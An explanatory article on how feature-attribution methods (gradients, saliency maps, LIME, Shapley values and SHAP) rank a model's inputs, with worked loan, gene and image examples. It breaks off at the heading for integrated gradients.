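# The difficulty of ranking input variables and tracing how an AI model reaches a prediction

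## What it means to ask which input mattered

Machine-learning models score loan applications, flag scans for doctors and sort job candidates. A model takes in information about a case, in the form of input variables (most papers call them features), and returns an output such as a probability or a category. People affected by the output tend to ask which inputs drove it and how much each one counted. Researchers answer by giving each input a number, called an attribution, and ranking the inputs by the size of their attributions. There are many methods for doing this, and they often produce different rankings for the same model and case. Some of the differences come from approximation and error, and some arise because "important" can mean at least five different things.

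The lawyer Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, introduces trained models with a small example, a program that predicts how fast somebody can run a mile:

predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

Height, weight and age are the inputs, and the mile time is the output. A, B and C are the learned weights. A training algorithm uses the recorded mile times of hundreds or thousands of people to adjust A, B and C until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded times. After that, the model is the formula with three numbers filled in. A programmer could write a formula of the same shape by hand. Bathaee imagines a university that multiplies each applicant's test score by 10 and grade average by 6. Somebody picked those numbers and could say why, whereas a learned weight is whatever value made the errors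 small.

A deep neural network is also a formula, but one prediction can take millions of multiplications with nonlinear steps in between, and no person can follow them all, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Showing the mile-time model is enough to explain it, but showing a network's weights explains very little. People therefore use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Often the analyst alters the inputs of some sample cases, runs the model on them and summarises how the outputs changed, without examining the model's internals.

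*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes post-hoc explanation from transparency, which means some understanding of the model's mechanism. One form of transparency is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which requires each input, weight and step to have a meaning that a person can understand on its own. Lipton also includes understanding of the training algorithm, but that matters less here. The mile-time formula is both simulatable and decomposable. Larger models can be one without the other, which matters for Bathaee's account of why models are opaque.

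### Strong and weak black boxes

Bathaee wanted to know what happens to legal tests of intent and causation when nobody can reconstruct how a program reached its decision. For that purpose he divided opaque models into two classes. A strong black box has a decision-making process that is "entirely opaque to humans". There is no way to determine

- how the AI arrived at a decision or prediction,
- what information is "outcome determinative", or
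- a ranking of the variables in the order of their importance.

Working backwards from the outputs does not help either. The process inside a weak black box is also opaque, but people can reverse engineer or probe the model to obtain "a loose ranking of the importance of the variables". The ranking may let them make limited and imprecise predictions about what the model will do.

Bathaee adds in a footnote that both classes are "idealizations" and that a real AI may show only some of the constraints. The footnote is important because anyone who can run a model can rank its inputs, if only crudely, by changing each one in turn and recording how far the output moves. A model that people can run therefore almost never fully meets the last condition of the strong definition. It is harder to establish what such a ranking measures and whether to believe it.

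Bathaee gives two causes of opacity, complexity and dimensionality. Complexity makes deep neural networks opaque. These networks consist of layers of artificial neurons, small units that each combine numbers from the layer before and pass on a result. In his account, thousands or hundreds of thousands of neurons produce a decision together, and no single neuron encodes a distinct part of it. A cluster may correspond to an eye or an arm in a photograph, but often it corresponds to nothing a person would recognise. Bathaee compares the network's knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which a rider can describe in detail without enabling anyone else to balance. Researchers have since learned to trace some of the computation inside networks. Bathaee's argument about complexity concerns how the output arises, so an analyst can still vary the inputs and observe how the output changes.

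Bathaee attributes the opacity of support vector machines, a much simpler kind of model, to dimensionality. To predict a person's sex from height and weight, for example, a support vector machine plots people by those two variables and draws a line between the two groups, placed to leave the widest possible gap on either side. With three variables the line becomes a plane. With 17 variables, or 1,000, nobody can visualise the boundary, and some support vector machines also use curved boundaries. Bathaee concludes that a support vector machine with dozens or hundreds of variables is a black box.

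A linear support vector machine separates classes with a straight boundary. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and assigns the class by the sign of the total. Nobody can picture such a model with 1,000 inputs, but a spreadsheet can still sort its 1,000 weights.

Guyon, Weston and colleagues, including Vladimir Vapnik, who invented the support vector machine, had done this sixteen years earlier in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (2002). Their leukaemia data held 7,129 gene-activity measurements per patient, and their colon data 2,000 per tissue sample. They put the measurements on a common scale and trained a linear model, then repeatedly ranked the genes by squared weight, removed the lowest and retrained. With all 7,129 genes, the model classified 85 per cent of 34 leukaemia test patients correctly. It classified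 all 34 correctly with the last 16 genes remaining, and again with the last 8. The test set was tiny, and Guyon and colleagues urge extreme caution about the absolute figures. Still, the ranking carried information about the model's inputs, even though there were thousands of them.

In Lipton's terms, a very wide linear model is not simulatable but can still be decomposable. Lipton uses such models to challenge people who call linear models interpretable and neural networks not, since a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact network. *Methods Overview* adds that people can still interpret the individual coefficients of a regression with hundreds of inputs. Bathaee's argument is somewhat stronger when the boundary is curved, because the model then has no single weight per input to sort. The curvature causes that problem, and the number of variables only makes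 it worse.

In the gene study, Guyon and colleagues also compared their selection method with an older one that scores each gene separately, by how well its activity alone tells the two leukaemias apart. When each method chose 16 genes or fewer, the two lists had at most a quarter of their genes in common, even though both methods used the same data and were fully open to inspection.

### Slope and contribution

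Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula 2a + b, where a and b are two facts about the applicant, each averaging 0 across all applicants. One applicant has a = 0.5 and b = 3, so their score is 2 × 0.5 + 3 = 4. Which input mattered more?

If the question is about sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, then a ranks first. The score rises by twice any small increase in a, a slope of 2, but only by the amount of the increase in b, a slope of 1.

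Now suppose the applicant asks why the score is 4 when the average applicant scores 0. The input a is 0.5 above its average and adds 2 × 0.5 = 1. The input b is 3 above its average and adds 1 × 3 = 3, so b ranks first by contribution, with three times as much as a. These contributions are additive, meaning they sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction: 1 + 3 = 4 − 0.

Both rankings are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model computes. They differ even though the whole model is visible and the arithmetic is exact. The question of importance is therefore ambiguous even for a transparent model, and opacity makes it harder to answer.

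Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a similar example with money. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An investor who wants to know where to put the next dollar should look at the slopes, and they favour the second investment almost ten to one. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first and only $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints that last figure as $1,000; the order is the same either way.)

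Slopes have a further trap, the units. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, considers a formula for a car's horsepower:

2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

Length has the largest coefficient, but only because it is measured in metres. If displacement were measured in litres instead of cubic centimetres, its coefficient would be 63, the largest of all, and every prediction would stay the same. Statisticians usually deal with this by dividing each numerical input by its standard deviation, as Rousseeuw notes, but that does not work for categories such as the purpose of a loan. He prefers to compare the terms of the formula, each of which is a coefficient times the input's distance from its average. Every term is in the units of the prediction, so the choice of metres or centimetres does not affect the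 comparison.

It is easy to confuse slope with contribution. Billa (2026) writes in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that in linear models the magnitude and sign of the weights "directly indicate contribution". In the lender's formula, however, the weights are 2 and 1 and the contributions are 1 and 3. The statement is fine as a rough guide when the inputs vary over similar ranges and nobody is asking about one particular person, but a refused applicant is asking about their own case.

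A zero slope can also mislead. If the lender caps the score at 10, neither a nor b has any slope for an applicant well over the cap, although together they put the applicant there. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate three claims in *Null importance* that people confuse when they call an input irrelevant to a model: that the slope is zero at this point, that the input makes no difference anywhere near this point, and that it makes no difference anywhere. An input that makes no difference anywhere has zero slope everywhere, but a zero slope at one point proves neither of the broader claims.

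Contributions depend on a baseline, which is the case or set of cases used for comparison. The example above used the average applicant. Suppose the lender instead compares the same person with its best customers, who average a = 2 and b = 3 and so score 7. Now a contributes 2 × (0.5 − 2) = −3 and b contributes nothing. The model and the applicant are unchanged, but a has gone from a minor point in the applicant's favour to the entire reason for the shortfall. Both baselines are valid, because one explains why the applicant scores higher than the average person and the other why the applicant scores lower than the best customers. If a list of contributions omits the baseline, the reader can't tell which comparison it explains.

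Which input mattered most also depends on whether the explanation is local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over many cases. (Ancona and colleagues use these words differently, calling slopes local and contributions global.) Rousseeuw ranks inputs globally by the standard deviation of each term across the data. If a and b both have a standard deviation of 1, the lender's terms have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so a ranks first globally even though b ranks first for the applicant with a score of 4. In Rousseeuw's model of 1,000 German loan applications, the purpose of the loan has the largest effect overall. The local explanation is quite different for the first application, in which a woman in her sixties wants a small, short loan to buy a television. Everything about the application raises her predicted chance of success except the high interest rate.

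One score per input cannot do all these jobs at once. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers in all, so D scores cannot summarise even that. It also proves that, for models built from linear pieces, one score per input cannot in general both capture the local slope and add up to the output. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*. They state as axioms the properties that people want from importance scores, for single cases and for whole datasets, and find that certain essential ones cannot all hold at once.

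### Accuracy, sufficiency and cause

Slope and contribution describe the formula and don't depend on whether its predictions are accurate. A third meaning of importance is how much accuracy is lost without the input. Raskutti and colleagues define this as the smallest error that a class of models can achieve without the input, minus the smallest error it can achieve with it. To estimate this, an analyst typically removes the input, retrains the model and compares the errors.

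Suppose repayment actually follows 2a + b plus noise, a and b vary independently, and we measure error by its mean square. Leaving out a then adds four times the variance of a to the error, and leaving out b adds the variance of b. If the variances are equal, omitting a adds four times as much error as omitting b. If the standard deviation of b is three times that of a, b matters more, by a ratio of nine to four. The ranking here depends on how much a and b vary across the population, not on any individual applicant's values.

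A variable's importance also depends on which other variables the model has. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the product of two independent variables, Z and W, plus noise. Because each has an average of zero, neither helps predict the outcome alone. They are useful only together, because the value of W determines the strength and direction of Z's effect, which is called an interaction. Adding W to a model with no other variables therefore improves nothing, but removing it from the full model eliminates all of the model's predictive power. Removing Z does somewhat less damage, because the example also includes an imperfect copy of Z that can partly replace it. Both ways of measuring predictive value are used in practice.

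Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also distinguish a fitted model's reliance on a variable from the variable's predictive value in the population. An attribution may describe the first accurately without reflecting the second. For example, a lender's model might rely heavily on an input that is pure noise. An explanation that ranked this input first would be correct about the model and very useful to anyone checking it, but it would not help predict who repays.

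For the many decisions that are yes or no, people who ask which input mattered often have a different question in mind, namely whether an input was enough to determine the decision or whether the decision needed it. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) treats an input as necessary if removing it changes the model's decision, and as sufficient if introducing it does. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends the idea to sets of inputs. A sufficient set preserves the output, and removing a necessary set leaves the output uninformative. *Methods Overview* includes two families of post-hoc methods that work along these lines. Anchors are rules that hold a prediction fixed however the other inputs change, and counterfactual explanations identify inputs whose change would produce a desired prediction.

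The applicant in the earlier example has a = 0.5 and b = 3, and "removing" an input means setting it to its average of 0. The score is 4 with both inputs, 3 with b alone and 1 with a alone. If the lender approves every score of at least 2, b is both enough and needed for approval, and a is neither. If the minimum is 3.5, both inputs are needed and neither is enough alone. If the minimum is 0.5, either input is enough alone, so neither is needed if the other is present. In all three cases, a contributes 1 and b contributes 3. An applicant therefore can't tell from a table of contributions alone, even a perfectly accurate one, whether the decision would have been different without a particular fact.

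In the remaining sense, an input matters if it causes the outcome in the world outside the model. Raskutti and colleagues define a causally irrelevant variable as one that can be set to any value, by intervention, without changing the distribution of the outcome. A model trained on records of what happened need not reflect causal relationships. Lipton describes a model, reported by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors treated them more aggressively. An explanation that listed asthma as lowering the predicted risk would be faithful to the model and accurate about the records, but a hospital that took it for a causal fact when deciding whom to treat first would withhold the care that had been keeping those patients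 alive.

Changing an input does change the *score*, and applicants can take advantage of that. Rousseeuw describes a young man whose predicted chance of success is 48 per cent. He could raise it to 89 per cent by saying that the loan is for a used car, asking for fewer months and having his mother fill in the application, which changes the age and sex on the form. A shorter loan might really be easier to repay, but stating a different purpose would not improve his finances.

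A similar problem arose in the gene study. When Guyon and colleagues trained on 31 of the colon samples, their method and the older one both ranked a smooth muscle gene first. Normal colon tissue contains more muscle than tumours do, so the gene separated the samples by their mix of cells and revealed little about cancer. With all 62 samples in training, the highest-ranked smooth muscle gene was 41st in the support vector machine's list and 5th in the older method's. Guyon and colleagues could recognise what the gene was measuring, which the weights alone did not show, because an earlier analysis of the same samples had estimated how much muscle each one contained.

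## Approximating the model around one case: gradients and LIME

A linear model has one slope per input, which is the same for every case. In other models the slopes change from case to case, but most of these models are nearly linear within a small enough region. Gradient methods and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) use this to explain single predictions. A gradient method calculates the model's slopes exactly at the case. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the case and fits a linear model to the outputs. Both methods rank the inputs, and both have problems with how small the region should be.

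### Gradients and saliency maps

A model's gradient at a given case is the list of its slopes (partial derivatives) there, one per input. An analyst ranks the inputs by the absolute size of their derivatives. The sign of each derivative shows whether increasing that input slightly raises or lowers the output.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a classifier's individual predictions with the gradient of the predicted probability. One of their examples is a model that separates points inside a right-angled triangle from points outside it. Over the whole dataset, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are equally important. Along either of the two shorter sides, though, the prediction depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and along the longest side it depends on both.

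For models that don't output a probability, such as support vector machines, Baehrens and colleagues trained a second, smooth classifier to imitate the original and used its gradient. They had to choose how much to smooth. Light smoothing made the imitation most accurate, but its gradient was zero except near the class boundaries. Very heavy smoothing made some of the gradients point the wrong way. LIME has much the same problem.

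Derivatives depend on the units of the inputs, as the coefficients of the horsepower formula did, so analysts usually multiply each derivative by the standard deviation of its input, again to put the inputs on a common scale. The ranking for one case then depends on the other cases in the data. Suppose that, for one applicant, a lender's model raises the probability of repayment by 0.004 for each extra €1,000 of income and by 0.01 for each extra year in the same job. If the standard deviations among the lender's applicants are €20,000 and 5 years, the scores are 0.08 and 0.05, and income ranks first. If the standard deviation of income were only €10,000, its score would be 0.04, and years in the job would rank first.

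Another option, called gradient × input, is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input, which cancels the input's units. However, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this implicitly uses a baseline of zero for every input, whether or not zero is a sensible comparison.

Pixels share one brightness scale, so units cause less trouble in images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a photograph by the size of the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog". In colour images they took the largest of each pixel's three derivatives, one per colour channel. These sizes can be shown as a picture, called a saliency map, in which the brightest points are the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. One backward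 pass through the network computes all the derivatives, so a map takes very little time to produce.

Simonyan and colleagues also used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but they had trained their network without any information about where the objects were. The maps clearly contain some of that information. Researchers test separately whether the maps are faithful to the network, for example by randomising its weights.

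Early saliency maps were often noisy. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) describes SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Before SmoothGrad, Baehrens and colleagues had suggested averaging gradients over a small window to limit the effect of outliers. Grad-CAM produces coarser maps. It uses gradients to find which feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer are associated with a class, then combines them into one picture.

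### When every slope is zero

Shrikumar and colleagues show a weakness of gradients with a small network that outputs the smaller of x1 + x2 and 1. When both inputs equal 1, their sum is 2, well over the cap, so a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1. Both derivatives are zero, and so is gradient × input.

Setting one input to 0 changes nothing either, because the other input reaches the cap alone. Setting both to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, yet each input scores zero whether it is judged by its gradient or by removing it alone. The same would happen with a loan applicant who has both a guarantor and collateral, if the lender accepts either one.

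When the gradient is zero because the case is at a peak of the predicted probability, Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives, which show which input matters but not in which direction. This fails where the surface is flat, as it is here. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to bring some of the noisy copies of the case below the cap. Methods that compare the case with a baseline, such as integrated gradients, credit both inputs.

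### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier. It needs only the model's outputs, so the analyst doesn't have to know the weights or calculate derivatives. For one prediction, the procedure is:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels.
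2. Make thousands of copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts missing. In an image, grey replaces the missing superpixels.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, with the closest copies counting most.
6. Read the coefficients as attributions and sort the parts by their size.

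Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model being explained, z is a copy in the form that f accepts, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros for present and absent parts. The squared term is g's error in imitating f on that copy, and the sum runs over all the copies. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02.

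Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K parts, which caps the length of the explanation. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so they select the parts with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit g using only those parts.

To test LIME, its developers trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Both results show that LIME can find the parts of an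 input that a classifier relies on, but they are weaker evidence that it ranks those parts correctly.

For tables of numbers, the standard software also divides each numerical input into four bins, so the coefficient refers to being in the same bin as the case. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. Inputs that the model ignores get zero, and if the model is linear, the coefficients are proportional to its own. But the explanation depends only on the bins, so two similar applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get completely different explanations. The constants of proportionality can also distort the ranking of inputs. In an experiment in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), two inputs had slopes of equal size, but one received a much larger coefficient.

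### The width of the neighbourhood

In the saturated example, LIME's coefficients depend on σ. There are four possible copies, and the output is 1 if either input is present and 0 if both are missing. If D² is the number of missing inputs and σ = 1, the complete copy has a weight of 1, each copy with one input missing has a weight of 0.37, and the empty copy has a weight of 0.14. The weighted average output is 1 when x1 is present and 0.73 when it is absent. In a linear fit with a constant term, the coefficient of x1 is the difference between these averages, 0.27, and x2 has the same coefficient.

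*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that weighting the copies has the same effect as keeping each part with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This makes the coefficients easy to calculate for any width. In this example, x1 affects the output only if x2 is missing, so its coefficient equals the probability that x2 is missing.

| Kernel width σ | Chance of keeping each input | Coefficient of x1 and of x2 |
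|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LIME fits a flat surface, as the gradient does, when the neighbourhood is narrow, and a sloped one when it is wide. This also holds when the copies vary the inputs continuously. If the copies are drawn evenly from a square centred on (1, 1), the fit is exactly flat as long as the square extends no more than 0.5 from the centre in each direction. If the square covers 0 to 2 for each input, the slope for each is about 0.09.

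The width can also change the ranking. Suppose the model has a minor third input, so that the output is the smaller of x1 + x2 and 1, plus 0.1 × x3. The coefficient of x3 is 0.1 at every width, but those of x1 and x2 are smaller than 0.1 if σ is below about 0.67 and larger if σ is above that, so x3 moves from first to last. Both rankings are correct for their own neighbourhoods. They differ because almost nothing is missing from the copies in the narrow neighbourhood, while many in the wide one lack both x1 and x2.

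There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that as the kernel widens, the explanations become more stable but the linear model fits less well. The choice matters most near a boundary between classes, where *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) finds that narrow and wide kernels give significantly different attributions. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best available strategy is to try several settings and see whether the explanations make sense. This is a poor test of whether a model behaves sensibly, because analysts will tend to discard settings that make it look strange.

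Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured the effect of width using 1,000 German credit records with 20 inputs each. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the records and explained its predictions for the rest. They set the width to the median distance between records, then halved it. One coefficient in five changed sign, so a fact that counted in an applicant's favour at one width counted against them at the other.

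### How far the ranking moves between runs

Even with all the settings fixed, each run of LIME draws new random copies and fits a slightly different model. Tan and colleagues found that the weights are a main cause of this instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues had credited them with making the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". For an image with 20 superpixels and the default width for images, 0.25, a copy with one superpixel missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most copies have around half missing, and only about 2 in 100,000 have one or none missing.

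Nearly all the copies therefore get almost no weight. The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, and because the data have so little weight, this penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph, with 16,384 copies each time and different random seeds. The similarity of the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical.

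Tables with few inputs give steadier results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data, repeating each explanation five times. Each run used 12 inputs and 5,000 copies. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means the same order, and the top three inputs were typically the same. However, the linear models accounted for only about 55 per cent of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs around a typical case, so a ranking can be stable even when the approximation behind it is rough. An older test, in *S-LIME* (2021), found less stability. It ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer case, with 1,000 copies and the top five inputs selected each time, and only three inputs appeared consistently.

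For images, much depends on how the analyst divides the picture. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared several ways of dividing the page by the average rank correlation between runs:

- 0.43 with Quickshift, a standard superpixel method
- 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel method
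- 0.93 with boxes around the text
- 0.98 with a plain 4 × 4 grid

Telnoff and colleagues credit the improvement largely to regions that follow a document's structure, but in their results the number of regions seems to matter more. The 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most stable, while text boxes combined with a fine 30 × 10 grid scored only 0.62. Fewer regions mean fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of copies.

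The content of the regions affects what an analyst can discover. Many documents in this dataset carry printed identification codes that reveal their type, and networks learn to rely on them. Among 60 images that Telnoff and colleagues checked, LIME ranked the code first in 15 when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five for only 5 of those 15 documents. For the other 10, its average rank was about 39, too low for an analyst to notice.

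### Repairs

Researchers have published so many versions of LIME that *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) offers a regularly updated website to help people choose. Many of the fixes change how LIME samples altered copies of the case. *S-LIME* keeps adding copies until the selection of input variables is stable. *Green LIME* (2025) chooses the copies using the statistical theory of experimental design, and *ABLE* (2025) builds the neighbourhood from pairs of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a model's prediction.

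Tan and colleagues propose two fixes for LIME. The first draws copies close to the case, whereas LIME draws them everywhere and then gives most of them almost no weight. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME with far fewer copies. In the saturated example, it would reach 0.0000001 at the default image width much sooner, which makes the answer repeatable but no more informative. The second lets the analyst choose the distribution of copies. If the copies are the original plus random noise, the result is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are therefore closely related methods that use different neighbourhoods.

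*OptiLIME* sets the width by balancing stability against fit. This requires many LIME runs per explanation, and the analyst still has to decide how much fit to give up. A precaution that needs less computation is to repeat the explanation and report how much it varies. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that a small number of runs is usually enough to estimate this variation for LIME, although five were too few on one dataset. Patel recommends the same check before attributing a change in an explanation to a change in the data. When he rounded people's ages into bands before giving them to the model, LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in only two of six versions.

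Other repairs replace the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits a nonlinear one and reports significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a form of decision tree. A more flexible model can describe the saturated example perfectly. A tree needs only two tests. If x1 is present, the output is 1. If not, the output is 1 when x2 is present and 0 otherwise. But the tree has to test one input first, so a ranking based on the order of the tests would put x1 above x2, although the model being explained treats them identically.

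## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

In the saturated example, x1 gets the credit if a tree tests it first, and explaining a prediction by changing its inputs one at a time has the same problem. The network outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Whichever input changes first gets credit for the whole rise, because changing the other input afterwards adds nothing.

A model that multiplies x1 by x2 also goes from 0 to 1 between these two points, but if the inputs change one at a time, the first change has no effect and the input that changes second gets all the credit. The order doesn't matter in the lender's formula, 2a + b, because a adds the same amount whatever the value of b. When inputs interact, the model doesn't determine how to divide their joint effect, so somebody has to choose a rule. The two best known are Shapley values and integrated gradients.

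### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff that players earn together. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount the payoff rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders of joining. The saturated example has two orders. x1 adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its value is 1/2, and so is the value of x2. The product x1 × x2 gives the same split.

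What a player adds depends only on who has already joined, so the formula groups the orders by the set S of players who came before player i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is the payoff that the players in S earn without the others. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i. The first bracket is the probability that a random order places exactly the members of S before i, and the second is the amount i adds to their payoff.

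Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the whole payoff.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- If a game's payoffs are the sum of the payoffs in two other games, each player's value is the sum of their values in those two games.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which uses games whose value is 1 if every member of a certain set takes part and 0 otherwise. Players outside the set add nothing, so they get 0. The members are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so the fourth condition fixes each player's share. The saturated example is a game worth 1 if x1 is present, plus a game worth 1 if x2 is present, minus a game worth 1 if both are. So x1 gets 1 from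 the first game, 0 from the second and −1/2 from the third, a total of 1/2.

The conditions therefore settle the problem of order by splitting every joint effect equally among the inputs involved. This is a reasonable convention about fairness, but it adds no information about how the model works.

### Turning a model into a game

A game can go ahead with some of the players absent, but most models need a value for every input. To treat the inputs as players, an analyst has to define v(S), which is what the model "predicts" when only the inputs in S are known. Sarpong and Commey list three common definitions:

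- **Baseline:** take the inputs in S from the case and the others from a single reference case.
- **Marginal,** also known as interventional: do the same with many reference cases, usually records from the training data, and average the outputs.
- **Conditional:** average the model's output over cases that have the same values as this one for the inputs in S.

The marginal and conditional definitions give the same attributions if the inputs are independent, but can give different ones if the inputs are correlated. The conditional definition can then assign credit to an input that the model does not use.

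Shapley's proof applies only after someone has chosen the game v, which assigns a value to each set of inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found so many definitions of v in use, with such different results, that they called the uniqueness result meaningless. That is slightly overstated, since the proof still rules out every other way of dividing a given game's total among the inputs. But it can't justify a particular ranking without a reason for choosing that game. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline definition, for which they prove uniqueness from conditions on the model itself. One condition is that changing units must not change the attributions, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

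The payoff can be something other than a prediction. In a global method called SAGE, v(S) measures how accurate the model is over a dataset when it has only the inputs in S. The Shapley values then divide the model's accuracy, rather than one applicant's score, among its inputs.

### SHAP and how it samples

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko were already using Shapley values to explain individual predictions in 2010. The idea became popular with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, along with software. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number, the attribution, for each input that is present. They proved that, for a given way of treating absent inputs, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The constant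 and the attributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get 0, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs.

LIME does not always meet the first condition. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, collateral or a long employment record, and an applicant has all three. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. With an unlimited kernel width, LIME's coefficient for the guarantor is 1/4, the chance that a random copy of the applicant lacks both of the other two. The three coefficients add up to 3/4, although the output is 1 with all three facts and 0 with none. The Shapley values are 1/3 each.

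In a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP values equal the contributions in the lender's example, with the average applicant as the baseline. SHAP extends that calculation to models with interactions.

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation. Since this is hard to estimate, they suggest assuming that the inputs are independent, which turns it into the marginal definition. Their general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, follows nearly the same procedure as LIME. It picks a random selection of sets of inputs. For each set S, it keeps the case's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the others from background records, and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a linear model to these averages, but with different weights from LIME's. For a set of s inputs out of n, the weight is

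(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 20 inputs, a set of 1 or 19 has a weight of 0.05, and a set of 10 has about 0.000001. LIME favours copies that are nearly complete, whereas KernelSHAP gives equally large weights to sets that are nearly empty. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. In practice this forces the linear model to match the average prediction and the actual one exactly, which makes the attributions additive.

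Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the sets of inputs gives the exact Shapley values. A fit to only a sample of the sets gives an estimate. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, KernelSHAP draws sets with probabilities proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and full sets. A new run draws different sets, so the estimates change and inputs with similar values can swap ranks.

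### Integrated gradients

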